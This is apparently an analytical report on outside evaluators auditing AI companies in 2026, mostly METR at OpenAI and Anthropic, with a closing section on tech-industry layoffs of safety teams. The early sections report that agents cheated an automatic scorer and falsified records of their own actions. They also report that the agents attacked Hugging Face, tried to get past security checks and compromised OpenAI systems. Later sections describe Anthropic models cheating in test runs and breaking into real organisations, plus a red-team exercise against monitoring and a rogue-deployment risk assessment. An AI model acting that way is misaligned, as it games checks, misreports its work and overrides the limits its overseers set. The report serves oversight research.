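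Even in six days, the three could not have read all the material. Each would have had to get through about 70 transcripts a day, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of words that models process). They handed most of the reading to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In the same newspaper report, Wijk called the analysis "very credulous" and Greenblatt joked about a "slop-vestigation".

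The investigation also had a conflict of interest, because GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the analysis and accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators acknowledge that they could not rule out that it misled them, though they noticed no case of it lying. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have been reassuring.

### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an unreleased research model. The trouble started with exercises that could not be solved in the permitted way. ExploitGym's designers estimate that these made up 30 to 40% of the total. Agents stuck on them worked together to find ways to cheat the automatic scorer. They turned to Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked, whereas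 earlier accounts had stressed the theft of answers.

The agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was wrong, but this rarely changed what they did. The investigators searched every transcript for agents that considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone. In around 7% of the transcripts, an agent falsified the record of its own actions, always in small tests that were easy to spot.

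Press accounts have correctly described agents covering their tracks, but in the reasoning that the investigators saw, the agents only rarely and weakly considered hiding anything from people. They falsified records to fool the scorer and often tried to get past automatic security checks. This is the most reassuring result in the report, but also the one most weakened by the terms of the investigation. It relies on scans by the credulous AI analysts, and the evidence ends on 13 July. In the following days agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems, where a wish to hide from people would have mattered more than it did when they were trying to fool a scorer.

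OpenAI published its own technical report the same day. OpenAI says it also worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. Its report covers the whole episode of about two months, but in less depth than the other report covers one week. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

### Can an inquiry on these terms be independent?

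Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, told the New York Times that the investigation covered a small part of the events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably matters more for judging how serious the incident was and whether the company has dealt with it. OpenAI said the investigation stopped at 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. That date suits an inquiry into the attacks on Hugging Face, but an inquiry into OpenAI's control of its agents would have had to continue past it.

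Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected the intellectual property argument. She argued that inspectors get access to nuclear systems and aircraft, whose makers also have secrets. Kokotajlo complained more broadly that no law had required OpenAI to let anyone in.

The investigators, replying partly in a footnote, write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, that a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next incident, and that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They still stand by their substantive claims. They add that OpenAI answered their questions openly, gave them more data when they asked, and set a strong precedent. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI redacted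 nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes otherwise.

An inquiry can weigh evidence independently even when someone else controls which questions it may ask. Adan and colleagues draw a similar distinction between contributing to an evaluation and setting its framework. The investigators handled the evidence well. They published findings that embarrassed their host, tested whether the data it gave them was complete, and disclosed the pressures on their own judgment. The critics' objections are also sound, but they mainly concern the questions, and the footnote does not answer them. OpenAI decided which seven questions it would allow, and a reader learns nothing from the report about whether the company's safeguards had been adequate.

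OpenAI let the investigators publish agents' reasoning that made the company look careless, but it redacted details about how it had trained and used the main model. It had already excluded from the investigation's scope the question of how the behaviour arose in training. These choices suggest it was more worried about competitors than about bad publicity, which is better than the reverse. However, anyone trying to prevent a repeat needs to understand the training, and outsiders still know very little about it.

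### Who acted as host

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical point of contact for the investigators. He had joined to study whether people can catch misbehaving models by reading their reasoning. Mikita Balesni, who had helped found Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, was also involved in OpenAI's work on the incident. Both were alignment researchers who kept their posts through the summer's changes, and neither seems to have belonged to Preparedness.

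The investigators needed many kinds of help from inside OpenAI. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth, partly to learn how OpenAI had assembled the datasets. An OpenAI researcher helped them check that nearly 19 million further entries were not messages between agents. Anti-hacking filters hindered their analysis until OpenAI gave them a version of its model without the filters, which they call crucial. OpenAI also raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Someone had to request each of these things internally during an emergency, and know whom to ask.

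It is not known whether Korbak or anyone else also argued for the second and third visits, so the depth of the access can't be credited to him. The decision to invite outsiders must have come from people with more authority, and they had strong reasons for it. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, the attack was public, and METR had just published a plan for investigating such incidents.

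This is why OpenAI could give investigators deep access during the weeks of the reorganisation. The scandal gave the company a motive, whereas a safety team normally has to persuade it to grant access. Staff with the right knowledge were also still there to do the work. If OpenAI had laid them off, its leaders could still have invited the investigators, but few employees could have explained the data. The episode is therefore poor evidence about routine testing. Nobody has shown that a small group's request for early access to an ordinary model was treated any better or worse after July 2026.

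### The hosts lose their jobs

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

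The dismissals followed a leak inquiry. In September a news article had described the design of Astra, a new model whose reasoning is harder for people to follow. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set Signal messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed them in separate meetings, all at 2 p.m.

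The two sides disagree about why the three were fired. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI's research leaders replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described, and that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints their note in full.

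OpenAI has published no evidence, and the three say they never received a written explanation. Wang's own account supports the company on one point. She wrote that she was dismissed for opening an executive's email, using access she had once had for work and that the IT department had failed to remove. That has nothing to do with METR, and it is consistent with OpenAI's statement to NPR, in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. It does not explain Korbak's case, since the company had appointed him to talk to the auditors. METR, which could have described his conduct towards it, declined to comment.

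OpenAI had already fired a safety researcher over an alleged leak in April 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, said he had only shared a harmless document with three outside researchers. A company has to protect valuable secrets, but some of the secrets at stake were things a safety auditor wants to know. For example, whether people can still read a model's reasoning depends on the model's design, so an employee who discusses that design with an auditor may be both doing their job and breaking company rules.

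The worst effect for outside auditors may be on the staff who remain. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their former colleagues no longer knew which contacts with outsiders were allowed. They asked the company to keep its promise on outside evaluators and to write down how staff may work with them. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Wang feared that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers.

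### Four new assessors

The three had also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but on 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which studies how AI systems behave) and Goodfire (which analyses the inner workings of models). The access is wider than in August in some ways. METR is allowed to run intermediate versions of a model from OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far, whereas in the summer it could not question the main model at all. Apollo's six people will work inside OpenAI for four months.

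The assessors' access still falls well short of an employee's. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that the assessors cannot read staff discussions on the messaging service Slack, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI concedes that its agreed work with METR is narrower than METR proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves many of the assessors' staff and can choose which employees the assessors speak to. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support the objection.

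The change since August is clearest in the rules on talking to staff. The summer's report includes a statement to the investigators by several OpenAI researchers that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from such a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. OpenAI could have redacted the remark in August too, but the default has changed from publishing unless the company objects to withholding unless it agrees. Employees who are already nervous about talking to auditors now have less chance of being heard through them.

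Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in what they could see. He asked colleagues why such talks were necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second study in early 2027, with information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. METR and OpenAI have not yet agreed on the scope of a broader review of the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents.

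## METR at Anthropic and three other companies

Anthropic began showing METR its safety staff's unpublished work in 2025. Between October 2025 and November 2026 METR published six reviews and assessments of the company, on terms that changed several times. The case shows in unusual detail what safety staff do for an auditor, and it allows a rough check on whether METR's findings grew gentler as the two organisations grew closer. It cannot show what auditors lose when a safety team goes, because there was no layoff or reorganisation that would allow a before-and-after comparison.

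### The first risk report

A risk report is a company's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are. Four Anthropic employees wrote the company's first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for duties it might later take on under its own safety policy. Two other employees reviewed it. It assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful actions a model might take on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and argued that the risk was very low but not negligible. It supported this conclusion with three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable on tasks that took it more than tens of minutes, it could not dependably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have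 dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

METR started its official review on 20 August 2025 and finished in late October. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its small team received redacted and unredacted versions of the report, a draft of the internal review, and sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour. It also saw the internal evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 fell short of one of the company's danger thresholds. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel and was allowed to talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

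METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its judgement would depend on, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability, and that METR was reading the model's reasoning as the model produced it, not a summary. A company could answer such a list falsely or carelessly, so METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic called for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and others in private. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person, whose account broadly matched the checklist. One interview is weak evidence, but the method is sound, because an employee who does not know what the company wrote could contradict a false answer.

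The checklist helped uncover a mistake by Anthropic's own staff. Safety staff read a model's chain of thought to see whether it is planning something harmful. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while behaving as before. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put a negligible amount of this pressure on the chain of thought. The in-house team had the data to find the error, but it looked again only after METR asked for details. It then found that the amount might not have been negligible. Anthropic's staff revised parts of the risk report and later published more about the problem.

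METR still disagreed with parts of the final version. It thought Opus 4 might do simple harmful reasoning "instinctively", without writing any of it down. It also thought the model might recognise tests of its behaviour, which would make good results less reassuring. Even so, METR concluded that the risk was low, largely because Opus 4 was not very capable. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published review listed three significant and nine minor. Some of the published issues were new, so Anthropic settled more points than the drop suggests.

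Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR found them small and justified, but recommended that Anthropic summarise one withheld subject that had influenced METR's judgement. Anthropic did so. METR's access did not allow it to directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

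In February 2026 Anthropic shared with METR a draft risk report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR sent back its criticisms on 25 February and received a revised version on 3 March. It published reviews of both versions and advised readers to use its review of the original draft. Two significant issues and six minor ones in that review do not appear in the review of the revised version.

Anthropic redacted five passages from the public version of its sabotage risk report but kept them in the private version, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. METR thought that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic and given the public little information, though it would have released part of one. Anthropic's staff also answered more than two dozen questions from METR.

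Some of the answers settled objections in private. For example, METR wanted to know why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained and METR withdrew the point, but readers of the review cannot know what the explanation was. Other answers made METR more doubtful. Anthropic told METR about methodological problems in a test of how well the model could complete a hidden task without attracting attention, and said the test had probably overstated the model's skill. METR then worried slightly less about the model and slightly more about mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. Staff who only wanted a good review would have had little reason to tell METR this.

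METR's main objection concerned Anthropic's tests for harmful goals and behaviour. It knew of several kinds of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there were more. While measuring the two models' abilities, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, though it had not run the two under identical conditions.

METR also doubted the evidence about the limits of the model's abilities, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. According to the risk report, none of the 16 believed that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for a junior researcher within three months. Five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. Anthropic was asking the question and had a stake in the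 answer, although employees who use a model every day are a natural source for such a judgement.

Staff opinion was a problem again in May, when METR reviewed a different argument from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the evidence did not support this. Anthropic's staff survey had too few participants and too few possible answers, and Anthropic had counted one missing reply as a "no". The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could dangerously speed up AI research well before it could do all of the work.

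METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed in the end because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating an important field. Anthropic prepared changes in response. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the revised text, METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

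### Reviewing an argument or building one

In each of these reviews, Anthropic's staff set out the argument, including the nine routes to catastrophe in 2025 and the eight in early 2026, and chose most of the evidence. METR then looked for weak steps. This suits a small outside team because the people who know the models best do most of the work and have to write down claims that others can challenge. A reviewer can also say exactly which claim fails, as METR did in May. But a reviewer tends to focus on risks the company has already considered. A reviewer who rejects the company's evidence may also have no other evidence to use. METR could reach its own conclusion in May only because it had tested the model separately.

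An auditor building an independent assessment starts with its own question, decides what evidence would answer it, and asks the company for that evidence or runs the tests itself. This takes far more access and time. The auditor also has to learn how an unfamiliar company works, so it depends more on staff who are willing to explain it.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. As a result, she says, companies don't make standardised claims about this that anybody could cleanly confirm or refute, and she worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. If she is right, confirming every step of a risk report establishes less than the word "audit" suggests.

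### Three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic uses automated systems to monitor AI agents inside the company. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks testing some of these systems by acting as an attacker. An Anthropic employee had started the collaboration, separately from the risk reviews, and other staff were available to answer questions. METR (2026) reported that the researcher found several new weaknesses and that Anthropic had since fixed some of them. None of the weaknesses seriously undermined the main claims in the Opus 4.6 risk report.

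The exercise took place because one employee wanted an outsider to test the company's defences. Unlike OpenAI's invitation to investigators that summer, it did not follow a scandal. The outsider worked alongside people who could answer questions and pass on the results. The exercise also produced test material that METR expects to help improve the monitoring.

The researcher's 26-page report went to Anthropic, and only some METR staff saw a redacted version. Secrecy is sensible here because a public list of weaknesses would help people exploit them, but it means the public has to take METR's word for how serious the unfixed weaknesses are.

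### Four companies in one pilot

METR built its own argument in a pilot project with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public facts it could use, METR wrote a public report on all four.

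METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered the agents' means (what harm they could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the companies' safeguards would stop them). It concluded that agents at the time plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down. It expected the risk to grow within months, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July.

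METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. METR thanked employees at each company for working out a process that had no template. Meta took part in the same year that it set out to replace most of its content reviewers with AI. A company can evidently cut the staff who answer abuse reports and still host a test of its models, since the two jobs need different employees.

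The companies could not veto the public report, although under some earlier arrangements METR had needed approval to publish. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Each company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and METR flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Each could also withdraw for any reason, without public notice, until it had approved the use of its information.

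The right to leave silently probably helped persuade four competitors to join a new exercise. It also means that the report names only the companies that stayed. If a fifth had joined and then pulled out because its findings looked bad, readers would not know that it had taken part or that the findings existed.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. As of early December, there is no public sign that a second round has begun, but one could be under way unannounced, since the first round's report came out only after its assessment window had closed. METR also has much more work than in February, with researchers working inside Anthropic and a new agreement with OpenAI.

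### What METR held back

According to a footnote to the pilot's summary, METR's reliance on good relations with companies for access influenced the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions. The Hugging Face investigators later acknowledged this reliance too. METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

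Leaving out a claim that one cannot defend is ordinary good practice, so that admission is less damaging than it sounds. But METR decided what counted as defensible and relevant while hoping to be invited back, and nobody else can check those decisions. Avoiding comparisons has a more definite drawback, which is that a reader cannot easily learn from METR's report which company's safeguards were weakest. Testers who needed nothing from xAI published rankings with Grok at or near the bottom, but they could not know what METR had learned from seeing inside four companies.

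As one reader commented on METR's post, the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR stands by its claims and asks for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to assessors and the public. It also gave readers a reason to discount its findings by volunteering the footnote, which an auditor mainly interested in pleasing its hosts would not do.

### Company laptops and heavy redactions

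Anthropic kept a veto over METR's reviews for some time after the pilot. METR's reviewers based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, only on the company's internal risk report of August 2026, and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have stopped publication or redacted any part, but it removed nothing. It suggested changes, and METR made minor ones to wording and method without changing its conclusions. In the section METR reviewed, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

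METR's terms at Anthropic had changed by the time that review appeared. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these redactions in public without revealing the redacted information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

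METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing another chapter of the August risk report, is on the lowest and needs the company's permission to publish. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* explains that evaluators must also be independent of the company, for example by holding none of its shares and taking none of its money. These conditions address financial dependence but not the dependence on access that METR described in its footnote.

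METR's largest study of Anthropic began before this arrangement and ran separately from it. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI doubles the speed of its research progress. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August, it said it had not reached that point. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic invited METR to look into the claim, and METR spent 11 weeks on internal test scores, training data and interviews with researchers. METR says it received much more from Anthropic than it had expected.

 

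METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

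METR could reach that view partly because it had read the private version of the August risk report. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic staff thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible" the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An auditor could find this difference only if Anthropic let it read the private version.

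The public can check very little of the rest. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed, as far as it could, the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the published evidence includes employees' own estimates, from Slack polls and interviews, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR had criticised this sort of evidence in May, though this time it had much other evidence as well.

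Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster and so increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a better argument than commercial secrecy, which he also gave as a reason at a time when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. He said METR had complete independence to reach its conclusions. The safety leadership that gave METR access to the company's data thus defended the decision to withhold most of it from everyone else.

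### Whether closeness softened the findings

The terms and the redactions can be set side by side for five of METR's publications.

| Publication | What a company could do to the text | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Review, October 2025 | check it for confidential information | changed nothing |
| Review, March 2026 | redact it or stop publication | had one minor point reworded |
| Four-company pilot, 2026 | redact its own information or leave, but not stop publication | some supporting detail removed |
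| Review, October 2026 | redact it or stop publication | redacted nothing; METR made minor edits after feedback |
| Assessment, November 2026 | redact non-public information | removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR agreed with Anthropic in October 2025, called the company's evidence inadequate in May 2026, and suggested in November that Anthropic might have passed a threshold that it said it had not reached. The toughest of these findings came after METR had its deepest access. If dependence on Anthropic was softening METR's conclusions, it did not stop METR from contradicting the company on an important point.

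The softening that METR admits to instead affected which details and comparisons reached the public, which outsiders would need to check a verdict. This matters more as redactions increase. In March, when Anthropic withheld five short passages, a sceptical reader could follow most of METR's reasoning. In November, the reader mostly had to trust METR's judgement, and METR had already said that its relationships with companies affect its judgement calls.

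There is good evidence that allies inside AI companies helped METR learn more once it had access. Staff answered dozens of questions, corrected their own claims, sat for interviews and set up an exercise that led to fixes. The evidence that allies were the reason METR's access expanded so much in the autumn of 2026 is weaker. By then Anthropic's models had broken into real companies, its chief executive had publicly proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic had signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Safety staff may have argued for wider access, but public pressure and METR's own bargaining could be enough to explain it.

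### Anthropic's study of its own break-ins

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and said the models appeared to have believed their targets were part of a simulation.

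In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that took back much of this. Its staff now thought the models had tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their task recklessly. They wrote that they should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what it said it believed. They also conceded that their pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. An in-house team reached these conclusions before any outside investigator had reported, which is evidence against the view that such teams mainly protect the company.

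No outsider appears to have published a review of that assessment by early December 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, mentioned plans for an independent review by METR, and the September assessment announced a signed agreement. The agreement lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. It runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. These terms are better than those of the Hugging Face investigation, which had a fixed window and six days on site. The first eight weeks would have ended in November, so METR may have extended the work or may still be writing it up. Its November report on the speed of research came from a separate project.

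Anyone can also check Anthropic's interpretation of the most worrying incident, because the company published the transcript. The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported unauthorised actions by a Claude model in its own tests, which Anthropic said it would assess later.

METR's investigation led to the discovery of a fourth incident before it had produced any findings. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that their earlier search had missed. It included a break-in from January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. METR had reviewed the risk report on Opus 4.6 in March and written that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The January break-in happened in a private test, so that statement was accurate, but the model's clean public record was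 less reassuring than it seemed.

METR had advised Anthropic in October 2025 to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents and sharing them with reviewers. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The employees who answered METR's questions in March could not have mentioned the January break-in, because nobody at Anthropic had noticed it yet.

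## Why companies cut these teams

Twitter dismissed most of its ethics team, Meta broke up the group that ran CrowdTangle, and OpenAI moved its safety people from one unit to another. Anthropic, by contrast, kept its safety staff while METR was examining it. A company's reason for cutting a team suggests how it will treat outside auditors. If it needed to save money, it may hire again in a better year, and it has no particular reason to keep auditors away until then. If its leaders disliked the team's work, they will probably dislike auditors who do the same work.

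Twitter's 2022 layoffs and Meta's 2026 layoffs were each part of a much larger wave of job cuts across the technology industry. Some safety staff would have lost their jobs in those waves regardless of what anyone thought of their work.

### The layoffs of 2022 and 2023

Technology companies cut nearly 160,000 jobs in 2022 and more than 101,000 in the first weeks of 2023, according to Layoffs.fyi figures cited in Competition Policy International's *US Tech Layoffs Shrink ‘Trust & Safety’ Teams Endangering Compliance* (2023). TrueUp, which also includes cuts that companies have announced but may not have carried out, counts about 430,000 for all of 2023. That is the highest annual total since its series began in 2020, according to Infobae's *El sector tecnológico ya despidió a más de 200.000 personas en 2026* (2026).

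Companies had hired quickly during the pandemic, when people did more of their shopping, working and socialising online, and many were overstaffed when habits changed back. Meanwhile, the US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% by mid-2023. Higher rates make investors less willing to wait for profits, and shareholders who had rewarded growth began to ask for lower costs.

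Meta cut about 11,000 jobs in November 2022, roughly 13% of its staff, according to The American Bazaar (2026), and another 10,000 in 2023. Before the second round, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had hired many experts from outside engineering and would return to "a more optimal ratio of engineers to other roles". He did not mention safety teams, but many people who write content policy or deal with civil-society groups are not engineers.

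Other companies cut safety staff directly. Duffy (2023) reported for CNN, in *‘It’s an especially bad time’*, that Twitch, Amazon's livestreaming service, had laid off some employees who worked on responsible AI and on trust and safety. A former employee said Twitch felt comfortable cutting its own team because it had recently outsourced more of its handling of abuse reports. The in-house staff had also begun rewriting policies before problems arose, and the former employee thought outsourcing could not replace that work.

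Microsoft cut its Ethics and Society team in March 2023. The team had helped product developers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. Microsoft told CNN that the team had "played a key role" and that hundreds of its employees still worked on these issues, some in new teams that had grown significantly. A company can employ more people on responsible AI in total and still lose the group that explained the principles to its engineers.

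Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly cut Jigsaw, a unit that builds content moderation tools, by at least a third. Meta's main moderation contractor in Africa said it would cut 200 jobs as it moved out of content review. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026), a paper on careers for social workers in technology, advises readers not to treat such jobs as stable, because several companies dissolved or sharply reduced these teams in 2022 and 2023.

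### The layoffs of 2025 and 2026

The current wave is smaller than the 2023 peak but has lasted longer than many in the industry hoped. Three trackers count it differently.

| Tracker | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, Gray & Christmas | cuts announced by technology companies in the United States | 153,536 by the end of November | 178,450 by the end of November |
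| Layoffs.fyi | technology layoffs worldwide | 122,606 in the whole year | 135,446 by 29 October |
| TrueUp | technology layoffs worldwide, including some not yet carried out | about 211,000 in the whole year | 206,877 by 15 November |

The first row comes from Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, and Infobae collected the others. A weak economy cannot be the main cause, because Blumenfeld reports that US employers as a whole announced 41% fewer cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier, while technology companies announced 16% more. Technology cuts have slowed since the autumn, and only about 12,500 of the 178,450 came in October and November.

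Meta laid off about 8,000 people on 20 May 2026, a tenth of its staff, and closed 6,000 vacancies. In a memo quoted in OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026), Janelle Gale, Meta's head of personnel, said the cuts would help the company run more efficiently and "offset the other investments we're making", which were mostly in AI. Meta (2026) expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for the year. Analysts at the investment bank Evercore estimated that the layoffs would save about $3 billion (IBTimes UK, *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home*, 2026), enough to cover roughly eight days of that spending.

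Meta had considered much deeper cuts. In January its leaders began Project OT (Organization Transformation), a plan for AI agents to do much of the daily work of thousands of employees. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that executives explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%. They planned one round of cuts in May and another in November. On the night of 19 May, hours before the first round, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second. He then told staff that he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026.

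Meta's own data on the agents were disappointing. Punto Informatico's *Il piano segreto di Meta per sostituire i dipendenti con l'AI*, summarising Reuters' findings, reports that employees using AI produced 220% more code, but changes leading to new features for users rose by only 36%. Technical and security incidents rose by 40%. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, concludes that Meta dropped the harshest part of the plan because the technology had not delivered, but Reuters could not determine why Zuckerberg changed course. Employees were also in open revolt, and some investors were asking what Meta had to show for its spending.

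Meta confirmed the project existed. It said it had never intended to lay off 60% of its whole workforce, that several major units were not involved, and that the most drastic plans were scenarios it had not settled on.

### Did safety staff lose more than their colleagues?

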